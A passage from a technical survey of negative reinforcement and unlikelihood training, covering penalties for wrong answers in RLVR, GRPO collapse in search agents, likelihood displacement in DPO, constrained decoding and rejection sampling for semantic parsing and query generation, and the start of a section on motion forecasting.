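In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the separate effects of rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight answers to each problem in a batch. One version learned only from right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong answers, with a reward of −1.

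They then measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ generated answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 256 answers to a problem are right, the problem scores about 1% for one attempt and 58% for 64 attempts. A model must therefore keep some probability on unusual solutions to score well over many attempts.

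| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
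| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Wrong answers, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Penalising wrong answers produced most of the improvement on a single attempt without reducing the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so some of the differences at 256 attempts amount to one problem. The drop on MATH after training only on right answers is more reliable.

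The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Training that only penalised wrong answers raised its single-attempt MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with that mode on. Training that only rewarded right answers brought no improvement. The penalty seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

#### Why variety survives

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how training changes the logits. Rewarding a right answer lowers the logits of every alternative, including other right answers, while penalising a wrong answer raises them in proportion to the alternatives' probabilities. The penalty also barely affects tokens with a probability close to 1, such as common grammar, and it stops once the model no longer makes the mistake.

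Suppose a model begins a solution with valid method A (probability 0.5), valid method B (0.3) or an invalid method (0.2). One full step that rewards A raises A's probability to 0.68 and cuts B's to 0.18. One full step that penalises the invalid method instead raises A's to 0.62 and B's to 0.31.

This explanation depends on the program having only a few samples. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so with unlimited samples, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would have the same gradient. The loss of variety must therefore come from limited sampling or from practical details such as clipping. If the program happens to draw method A first, method B becomes rarer and is less likely to appear in the next batch. Rewards for right answers keep causing such shifts even after the model has mastered a problem.

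*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this view. The same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same problems, with both right and wrong answers. After the fifth pass through the data, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on new ones stayed at about 72%. The later updates mainly narrowed the range of correct solutions. Stopping earlier might therefore preserve much of that range without changing the loss.

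Evidence from other models is more limited. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points but lowered its score for 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that such training only sharpens existing abilities. But on a 30-problem test, a drop of that size would mean solving one fewer problem.

Penalising wrong answers isn't enough on its own for long training. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of updates, but not when they also rewarded right answers at a tenth of the weight. Their main experiments used only Qwen models, which are strong at maths before this training begins. This matters because penalties can redistribute probability only among answers that are already plausible under the model.

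### Right answers that lose probability

A penalty on a wrong answer can also make right answers less probable. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they generated eight answers, made a single GRPO update, compared the log probability of the right answers before and after, and then restored the model. For many questions, the right answers gained little probability or lost some. They usually gained much more when the update left out the penalties.

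The cause was often a wrong answer that was nearly right. One problem was to count the odd numbers below 30 that are prime. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The penalty applied to every token in that solution, though most of them would also fit a correct one.

Removing the penalties entirely isn't a good remedy. It lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. The researchers instead reduced the penalty on the tokens most likely to harm right answers. They gave each token $k'$ of a wrong answer the score

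$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\,h_{k'}\rangle$$

The sum covers every token $k$ of every right answer $i$ in the group. $h$ is the model's internal state just before it produces a token, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that penalising the token would also lower the probability of right answers. In the primes example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high.

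This repair, called NTHR, raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO in five experiments. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came almost entirely from solving five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem. That model's scores fell on two of the three larger benchmarks, so the evidence for better accuracy is modest.

#### Collapse in search agents

The side effect is more serious when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen models to answer questions with a search engine. With GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 updates. In one run, the probability of right answers fell slowly from about step 60, while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the model began to produce nonsense.

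By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers in that experiment began with a good search, one that found the same documents as the search in a right answer. GRPO penalised these searches because the final answers were wrong. As the searches became less probable, each penalty had a larger effect, because the push grows with $1-p$. The unlikelihood loss would instead have a smaller effect as the searches became less probable.

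The repair adds a loss that works only when a good action becomes less probable. For each token, let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in its log probability since the answer was generated. The extra loss for an action is

$$\sum_k \max(0,\Delta_k) \quad\text{if}\quad \sum_k \Delta_k>0, \quad\text{and zero otherwise}$$

If the log probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.5, +0.1 and −0.2, the action is less probable overall and the loss is 0.7, the sum of the two decreases. The researchers applied this loss to answers with zero or positive advantage. It acts much like the likelihood term in unlikelihood training, but only when a good output is becoming less probable.

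Training stayed stable for all four models with a weight of 0.2, but a weight of 0.01 only delayed one collapse by about 20 steps. The table shows the average share of exact answers on seven benchmarks for the two 7-billion-parameter models. The figures for GRPO come from the best point before its collapse.

| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0% | 39.6% |
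| PPO | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| GRPO with the repair | 48.0% | 48.3% |

For the base model, switching to PPO would have achieved more than half of the gain. For the instruction-tuned model, it wouldn't have helped.

### Preferred answers that lose probability

Ren and Sutherland found that DPO can make preferred answers less probable, as well as rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

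The squeezing effect can't fully explain this, because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. Razin and colleagues trace the problem to the way a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. In a simplified model with two dimensions, the vectors could be (−2, 1) for "Never", (−1, 1) for "No" and (1, 1) for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 0). One such step changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

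The same thing happened in safety training. The researchers had two chat models write pairs of answers to harmful requests and trained each model to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, even though the only goal of the training was to make the models refuse.

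They predicted which pairs would cause trouble by comparing the model's internal states. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of those states over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the two answers in a pair are too similar. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a likelihood loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. These results indirectly support the likelihood term in unlikelihood training, but suggest that it doesn't replace careful selection of negatives.

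Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several explanations, including similar answer pairs, the squeezing effect, limited model capacity and the initial fine-tuning. It identifies similar pairs as a likely main contributor. Displacement does the most harm in tasks such as maths, where only a few answers are right and the lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

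Two papers from 2026 change the preference loss to reduce displacement. *ACPO* (2026), for models that take images as well as text, limits the downward pressure on the preferred answer's probability. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward measures how much more probable it has become since training began. By the end of training, the preferred answers' reward was about +10 with ACPO and +2 with DPO, and the gap to the rejected answers was slightly larger with ACPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also reduced displacement, but this didn't consistently improve answers. On a chat benchmark, its method mostly matched DPO, but scored slightly higher on coding and lower on science and technology.

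### Aiming the penalty

Newer work tries to penalise mistakes more precisely. *TTPO* (2026) trains on problems without reference answers, treats any answer that differs from the majority as wrong, and applies GRPO only to those answers. In ordinary GRPO, rewards for right answers partly cancel mistaken penalties on the steps they share with wrong answers. Nothing cancels these penalties in TTPO, so it penalises only half of the tokens, chosen mainly because the model gave them a low probability. This spares most routine steps, but it could also spare a mistake the model was confident in.

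*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses feedback on individual steps to protect the correct beginning of a failed solution. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses the gradients of a reward model, a network that scores answers, to weight each token. In one penalised answer, the model named a search engine without enough clues, and the word "Google" got a larger share of the penalty.

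Precise penalties still cover only the mistakes that appear in the samples. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that GRPO concentrates its penalty on these few wrong answers, so a model may learn to avoid them instead of wrong answers in general. Varied mistakes may help. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models improved more on problems where the wrong answers in a group differed. Identical wrong answers mostly came from the same reasoning error, so the repeats add little to what the model learns from the first.

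### Choosing between a reward and an unlikelihood loss

The unlikelihood loss is the better choice when a check can identify the faulty token, such as an unbalanced bracket. It can use stored examples, doesn't need a group with both right and wrong answers, and weakens before it does much damage. A reward is better when the check can score only the finished output, as Lagutin and colleagues argue. Their results also support combining the loss and the reward when a program can compute both.

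For reasoning problems, Zhu and colleagues recommend weighting wrong answers more heavily than right ones, provided the model is already strong. This advice doesn't hold for open-ended questions. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such questions, and a language-model judge gave its answers an average score of 0.783 after training on good answers alone, compared with 0.544 after training only to avoid bad ones. Avoiding bad answers helps less when the model can still give many mediocre ones. The negative-only model did better on two other measures, including word overlap with reference answers. GRPO, which uses both kinds of answer, gave the most balanced results.

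The modified unlikelihood loss from Pei and colleagues narrows the gap between unlikelihood training and reinforcement learning. Four of these researchers also worked on the study of negative reinforcement. With the 4-billion-parameter model, their method gained 7.5 points, while reinforcement learning gained 1.3 points when it rewarded the model's confidence and 0.2 points when it rewarded agreement with the majority answer. Their method also needs only one solution per problem, which cut the time spent generating solutions by about 60%.

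The trained model wrote "Wait" and similar signs of reconsidering 7.5 times per answer, up from 3.6. After training that rewarded confidence, it did so 0.8 times per answer. None of these methods used reference answers. The comparison did not include GRPO with checked answers, the setting in which Zhu and colleagues found their gains.

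## Translating sentences into logical structures

Semantic parsing translates sentences into formal representations of their meaning. A program can often reject an output at the exact token that breaks a rule, whereas a checker for maths problems usually judges only the final answer. Zhang, whose training penalty was discussed earlier, used one such program to penalise tokens during training, block them during generation, and discard or repair finished outputs. This allows a direct comparison of methods that most other studies test separately.

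### The task and the check

The output is a discourse representation structure, a graph of the things and events in a text, the relations between them, and logical features such as negation. Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, encode "Mary didn't commit a crime" as a sequence that begins with a concept for Mary, the marker `NEGATION <1` and a concept for a past time. The rest of the sequence is:

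```
commit.v.01 Agent -2 Time -1 Theme +1 crime.n.01
```

`commit.v.01` is a concept, the first verb sense of "commit" in the dictionary database WordNet. `Agent -2` links it to the concept two places back, which is Mary, and `Theme +1` links it to the next concept, the crime. In the graph, three arrows lead from `commit.v.01` to Mary, a time before now and a crime. `NEGATION <1` opens a box and negates everything inside it. The fine-tuned language models in that study had 2 to 9 billion parameters and still produced ill-formed output for 1.5% to 4.9% of test sentences.

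Zhang's check is an automaton that tracks the concepts seen so far, the references that still lack a target, the boxes, and the links in the graph. After `commit.v.01 Agent -`, it accepts 1 or 2 but rejects 3, because only two concepts come before `commit.v.01`. After `Theme +1`, it rejects the end-of-sequence token until another concept appears. It also rejects any link that would create a loop, such as one from the crime back to `commit.v.01`.

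A context-free grammar, the usual tool for describing nested syntax, can't express these rules. Zhang's best parser generated 35 invalid graphs for 1,132 development sentences, and a context-free grammar would have caught only 9 of the 35.

Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on 600, 1,256 or 9,057 sentences paired with correct ("gold") graphs. The score, Smatch++, measures how closely a generated graph matches the correct one, from 0 to 100. Invalid graphs score zero.

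### Penalising rejected tokens

Zhang's penalty applies to the rejected tokens among the 32 most probable at each position of the gold graph, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. With 600 graphs, the check adds about a quarter of a second to each update.

The penalty therefore applies to rare violations that sampling would usually miss, and the automaton identifies the faulty token. But every prefix in the gold graphs is correct, so the penalty never applies after one of the model's own mistakes, a case that sampled negatives do cover.

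As noted earlier, likelihood training alone soon removes most of the rejected-token mass. With 600 graphs, the mass ended between 0.05% and 0.09% with likelihood training and at about 0.04% with the penalty. The penalty therefore had most of its effect early on:

| Training graphs | Lead after 10% of training | Change in final test score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | +3.6 | +0.74 (average of five runs) |
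| 1,256 | +11.0 | +0.87 (one run) |
| 9,057 | +3.9 | +0.33 (one run) |

The early leads were measured on development sentences. With the two smaller training sets, the penalised models matched the final likelihood model after 35% to 50% of the steps. That comparison somewhat favours the penalised models, because a model's last version isn't always its best. When Zhang compared them with the best likelihood checkpoint, only three of the seven runs overall caught up early.

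The final gains are too uncertain to rely on. In the five runs with 600 graphs, the change ranged from −4.15 to +5.01 points. When the automaton also blocked rejected tokens during generation, the penalised models scored 0.58 points lower on average than the unpenalised ones.

A parser can have a low rejected-token mass at gold prefixes and still fail often. Outputs average about 45 tokens, so a mass of 0.09% at every position would make only about 4% of sampled outputs invalid. In Zhang's sampling test, 55% of the outputs from a parser trained on 600 graphs were invalid. Most of these failures probably occur after the parser has departed from the gold graph, where neither the likelihood loss nor the penalty has trained it. On-policy negatives might help more with these failures, but Zhang didn't test them.

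The automaton also can't detect when a valid graph has the wrong meaning. *SQLoom* (2026), a method for training models to write database queries, uses a wider range of negatives. These include invalid next tokens, valid queries based on a misreading of the question, and queries in which a change was made in only some of the clauses that depend on it. A program that gives a definite answer, rather than a learned model, must confirm that each negative is wrong. The loss then compares right and wrong queries only at the positions the rule concerns, and never penalises a query equivalent to the correct one.

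### Hiding rejected tokens from the loss

Instead of penalising rejected tokens, a training program can remove them from the softmax before it computes the likelihood loss. The model then learns only to choose among legal tokens. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.4, another legal token 0.2 and a forbidden token 0.4. These are the pushes on their logits:

| Token | Likelihood | Likelihood and unlikelihood | Masked likelihood |
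|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.60 | +0.87 | +0.33 |
| Other legal | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Forbidden | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0 |

Masked likelihood trains the model to choose between the legal tokens, but not to avoid the forbidden one. In Zhang's experiment with 600 graphs, the probability mass on rejected tokens stayed at 3% to 4%. The model scored 3.23 on the development sentences without a mask during generation and 76.80 with one, slightly below the 77.86 from ordinary likelihood training with the same mask.

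English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, had reported better results with masked training. Temporal logic describes the order of events, for example in instructions to a robot. "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" becomes

$$\Diamond(\textit{red\_room} \land \Diamond\,\textit{green\_room})$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\land$ means "and".

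The system first uses BERT to replace phrases such as "the red room" with numbered placeholders, which makes instructions from different domains look more alike. A second model, T5, then writes the formula. At each step, the grammar allows only between 1 and 20 of the about 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The mask that excludes the other tokens is based on the correct formula during training and on the model's own output during generation.

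The table shows the share of correct translations on three datasets. NL2TL is an earlier method that also uses placeholders but doesn't use a grammar. Where there are two versions of NL2TL, the table gives the better result. For the last two rows, the researchers trained on the other two datasets.

| Method and training data | CW | GLTL | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL, 500 examples | 93.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
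| Grammar-forced, 500 examples | 97.7% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| NL2TL, 2,000 examples | 98.2% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Grammar-forced, 2,000 examples | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| NL2TL, other datasets only | 60.2% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| Grammar-forced, other datasets only | 63.2% | 41.1% | 21.2% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masked loss, because the system also creates its placeholders differently and applies the mask during generation. Zhang's results suggest that masking during generation could account for much of the gain, although Zhang trained only one model with masked likelihood. The datasets are also repetitive (CW has 2,130 sentences but only 39 different formulas), which helps explain why accuracy is nearly perfect on familiar datasets and much lower on new ones.

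English and colleagues prove that the masked loss is never higher than the ordinary loss. This holds for any model because the mask removes competing options from the softmax, so a lower masked loss isn't evidence that the model has learned more.

### Penalising the violation of a formula

An automaton works well for rules that it can check from left to right. Other constraints, such as the Sudoku rule that each digit appears once in every row, column and square, are easier to write as a logical formula over the whole output. Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model's output satisfies the formula. But for a model that generates one token at a time, computing that probability means adding up the probabilities of a huge number of outputs.

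Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, estimate this probability in the neighbourhood of one sampled output. Their program works as follows:

1. Sample an output from the model.
2. At each position, try every possible token while keeping the rest of the output fixed, and compute the probability of each alternative.
3. Treat the positions as independent and compute the probability that the formula holds.
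4. Use minus the logarithm of that probability as the loss.

Suppose two empty cells in a Sudoku row need a 4 and a 7, in either order, and the model writes 4 in both. Given a 4 in the right-hand cell, it assigns the left-hand cell a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. Given a 4 in the left-hand cell, it assigns the right-hand cell a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3. The estimated probability of a valid row is

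$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$$

and the loss is −log 0.46, or 0.78. The program doesn't have to decide which 4 was the mistake, as it would with the unlikelihood loss, because changing either cell can reduce the loss. The drawback is the cost of step 2, which requires the model to score every one-token change to the sample. Some formulas are also too complex for step 3.

A small recurrent network trained with this loss solved 28.2% of Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, compared with 22.4% without it. On a task of finding the optimal route across a game map, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0%, and the share of optimal paths from 62% to 66%. The gains were modest, and most of the Sudoku solutions still broke the rules.

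The loss was more effective against toxic text. The formula said only that none of the words on a list of slurs and swear words may appear. The researchers added it to a method that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its own non-toxic text. They then generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation:

| Training | No word ban | Listed words banned during generation |
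|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 34.1% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on its own non-toxic text | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| The same, with the formula loss | 9.8% | 9.2% |

The formula loss reduced toxicity more than banning the same words did, without raising perplexity. A ban acts only when a listed word is about to appear, and the model can still write an insult in other words. Training seems to have made the model less likely to begin toxic passages.

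### Blocking, completing and filtering

Zhang's comparison of methods that leave the model unchanged shows much larger effects than the training penalty. Local masking is the simplest form of constrained decoding, in which the automaton blocks each token that would break a rule. The filtering methods generate several outputs and keep a valid one, and the repair method keeps the valid beginning of a failed output and adds a generic ending. These are the test scores with a generous length limit of 320 tokens:

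| Method | 600 graphs | 1,256 graphs | 9,057 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 61.23 | 73.19 | 88.86 |
| Local masking | 75.24 | 81.29 | 91.88 |
| Accepting-path decoding | 76.46 | 81.68 | 91.97 |
| Filtering eight samples | 69.63 | 80.59 | 91.81 |
| Filtering four beam-search outputs | 73.05 | 81.43 | 91.39 |
| Repair after generation | 74.53 | 80.73 | 91.54 |

With 600 graphs, local masking added 14 points, while the training penalty added less than one point on average. With all the data, only 4.4% of unconstrained outputs were invalid, so no method could add more than a few points. The differences between the best methods could be due to chance.

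Local masking can still fail because an output may follow every rule until it reaches the length limit with a reference unresolved. Accepting-path decoding prevents this by always keeping a valid ending in reserve. After `person.n.01 help.v.01 Agent -1 Patient +1`, for example, the reserved ending could be `entity.n.00`, a generic concept that supplies the missing patient, followed by the end-of-sequence token. At each step, the decoder looks for the model's highest-ranked token that still allows a valid ending within the limit. If it finds none ranked above the next token of the reserved ending, it uses that token instead. Every output therefore ends within the limit, and the decoder never has to delete a token.

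This matters most when the limit is tight. With 68 tokens, enough for about 90% of the gold graphs, local masking scored 86.27 and accepting-path decoding scored 91.33. The gain came entirely from 74 graphs that local masking had cut off. On AMR, another graph notation, the gap was 6.4 points under a similarly tight limit. Deleting tokens from a truncated output until a valid ending fits worked nearly as well for both notations, but it doesn't suit applications that use tokens as soon as they appear.

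A developer doesn't have to run the mask on every output. With greedy search, masked and unmasked generation produce the same tokens until the first one that the automaton rejects. The parser can therefore generate without the mask, check the result, and use the mask only to regenerate failed outputs from the rejected token onward.

### Why failures cluster

Filtering works less well than you would expect from the average failure rate. With all the training data, 12% of sampled graphs were invalid, and all eight samples were invalid for 0.4% of sentences. If every sentence had the same 12% failure rate, all eight would fail for only about one sentence in 23 million.

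| Training graphs | Invalid samples | All eight invalid, if failures were independent | All eight invalid, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 1,256 | 33% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.000004% | 0.4% |

The reason is that 12% is an average over easy and hard sentences. Suppose 1% of sentences fail 90% of the time and the rest fail about 11% of the time. The average is still 12%, but each hard sentence has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of failing eight times in a row. Hard sentences that fail all eight times would then make up 0.43% of all sentences, close to the observed figure.

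In general, if $\pi(x)$ is the failure rate for sentence $x$, the expected share of sentences for which all $k$ samples fail is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(x)^k\bigr] \;\ge\; \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)]\bigr)^k$$

For two or more samples, the sides are equal only if every sentence has the same failure rate. Zhang modelled the rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The model predicted the results for eight samples fairly well when fitted to the first four for each sentence. If it also holds for more samples, doubling them to 16 would only about halve the unresolved share for the parser trained on 600 graphs.

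Hard sentences tend to be long. With 600 graphs, all eight samples failed for 18.9% of sentences in the longest quarter and 6.2% in the shortest. Hard sentences also tend to stay hard with more training data. The parser with the most training data left five sentences unresolved, and the parser with the least had also failed on all five.

If invalid graphs cluster on a few difficult sentences, those sentences would also supply a disproportionate share of the sampled negatives used in unlikelihood training. Repeatedly penalising these failures may not help the model find a valid graph if it gives every valid graph a low probability.

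### How masking distorts a model

Masking guarantees that each token is legal, but it can change which legal outputs the model prefers. Suppose a model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, it reaches a valid ending 1% of the time, and after B, 90% of the time. Among the valid outputs that the model would write by itself, the share that start with A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

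Since A can lead to a valid ending, the mask doesn't block it. A keeps its 50% probability, and the mask then forces the model towards endings it would rarely have chosen.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ordinary text. If the constraint forbids the word "malaria", a model should become less likely to write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". A mask only blocks the forbidden word when it is about to appear, after the model has already written a sentence that needs it.

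A token-level unlikelihood penalty has a similar weakness. It lowers the probability of the forbidden tokens after A and raises that of the legal ones at the same position, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of A. A reward penalty does, because it applies to every token in a failed output, and about 91% of failed outputs in this example start with A. Penalizing earlier tokens is useful here, though it is a problem when those tokens are harmless.

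Ideally, the decoder would correct masking by multiplying the probability of each legal token by the probability that the model, without masking, would go on to a valid ending. In the example, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.01 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.9. But computing the probability of a valid ending exactly would require considering every possible continuation.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate how likely an output is to be valid if it continues with a given token. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record whether each one is valid. The model learns to predict validity from the candidate token and from information the masking program already tracks, such as which brackets are open. Correcting token probabilities with these estimates brought the output distribution, on average, four to five times closer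 to the ideal than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Every output still obeys the grammar, because the correction changes only the probabilities of legal tokens.

Another approach is to adapt the language model to the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning, so the model generates only legal outputs. The model learns from rewards for complete outputs which legal tokens lead to good results.

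### What fine-tuning can't rule out

Training alone can't provide the guarantee that masking does. As Kim and colleagues point out, fine-tuning never sets the probability of a token to exactly zero, so any sequence that was possible before remains possible afterwards. This is true of the unlikelihood loss as well as PPO and DPO. If one output in a million breaks a rule, a billion outputs will contain about a thousand violations. Greedy search won't pick a token with a tiny probability, but training doesn't ensure that a rule-breaking token has a tiny probability for every new input.

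They also observe that fine-tuning on filtered text is an inefficient way to teach a model to avoid a word, because such text contains no explicit negative examples. The unlikelihood loss supplies these, which makes violations rarer but not impossible.

Kim and colleagues define the ideal as the original model restricted to valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If one valid sentence was 100 times as likely as another, it should stay 100 times as likely. They prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient model that generates one token at a time can match this ideal for every constraint. P ≠ NP is the widely held conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

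The proof uses a hypothetical model that writes a hard problem followed by a guess at its solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. The ideal model would write only problems that have solutions. Its probabilities would therefore show whether any given problem can be solved, so computing them quickly would provide a fast way to decide this, and no such method is thought to exist.

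Their own method, GUARD, combines training with rejection sampling. They train the model to come close to the ideal, then generate outputs until one passes the check. If $g$ is the ideal distribution, $a'$ the trained model and $g'$ the distribution of its outputs that pass, then

$$\text{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \text{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log(\text{acceptance rate})$$

The left side measures how far the trained model is from the ideal. This distance splits into the distortion that remains after rejection and the computation spent on rejected attempts, so better training limits both.

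In one experiment, a 30-token text had to contain the word "amazing". The original model, Gemma-2B, did this in 0.23% of attempts, or about one in 435. After training, the acceptance rate was 41.6%, so the program needed 2.4 attempts on average. In another experiment, a story with a sad opening had to end happily, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. Asking the original Gemma-2B to use the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning.

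### Rejection sampling that learns from failures

Plain rejection sampling from the original model produces exactly the ideal distribution, but it can reject a huge number of attempts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of rejections while keeping the distribution exact. The model generates without a mask. After each attempt, the program finds every token that the constraint would have forbidden at each position in the output and subtracts the probability of those continuations from future attempts.

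In the example with A and B, suppose the forbidden tokens come immediately after the first choice. Once the model has generated one output that starts with A, the program finds that 99% of the probability after A is on forbidden tokens. It reduces A's weight from 0.5 to 0.005, so A's share of the remaining probability falls to 0.005/0.505, or about 1%. A mask would have left it at 50%. The program keeps the first output only if it is valid, so early attempts don't distort the results.

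The researchers tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,034 questions from Spider, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. The table shows how often the model's queries returned the right answer.

| Method | Correct | Attempts per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | 57.8% | 1.11 |

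Both kinds of rejection sampling were about five points more accurate than masking, which suggests that the distortion from masking lowers accuracy. As expected, the adaptive version was no more accurate than the plain one, but it needed only slightly more than half as many attempts.

The adaptive method saves more attempts when valid outputs are rare. To test software that reads XML, a format for structured documents, the researchers needed 100 valid files. The adaptive method produced them in 440 attempts, while plain rejection sampling had not produced 100 after 2,000. The adaptive method's files also ran about 7,985 lines of the software's code, compared with 7,115 for files generated with masking.

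The method works less well when invalid outputs have little in common. For example, if a rule requires a particular word at position 20, each failed attempt rules out only the one text that led up to that position. In a test with database scripts, no exact method obtained 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts when the prompt included the grammar. Parys and colleagues suggest approximate sampling for such cases. Another option is to train the model first, as in GUARD, which raises the acceptance rate.

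## Predicting where road users will go

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go before it can plan its own path. The prediction model receives a road user's recent positions, a map and usually the positions of others nearby. It outputs a probability distribution over future paths, because a car at a junction may turn or go straight on, and a single average path could run between the two. A planning program then looks for the plan with the lowest expected penalty across these paths.

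Zhu, Zahran and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Forecasting with Unlikelihood Training in Continuous Space*, applied unlikelihood training to this task. They observed that leading models gave a high probability to unlikely paths, including some that crossed the road boundary. Their objective lowers the probability of predicted paths that conflict with the context, such as the map. It changes only how a model is trained, so it can improve existing models.

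On two datasets of real driving, nuScenes and Argoverse, the method avoided up to 56% of the predictions that conflicted with the context and improved accuracy by up to 9%. The improvement in accuracy is important because a penalty could easily keep predictions on the road while making them worse in other ways.

*Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (Boulton, Grigore and Wolff, 2020) describes the two datasets. In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, a model receives one second of movement and predicts the next six, at two positions per second. In Argoverse, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, it receives two seconds and predicts the next three, at ten positions per second.

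### Why likelihood training leaves bad paths

A recording contains only one future for each situation. The likelihood loss is very high if the model gives that future a low probability, so the model learns to spread its predictions widely. Predicting an implausible path raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for better paths.

*R2P2* (2018) addressed this with a second term that scores the model's own samples:

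$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\bigl[-\log \tilde p(x)\bigr]$$

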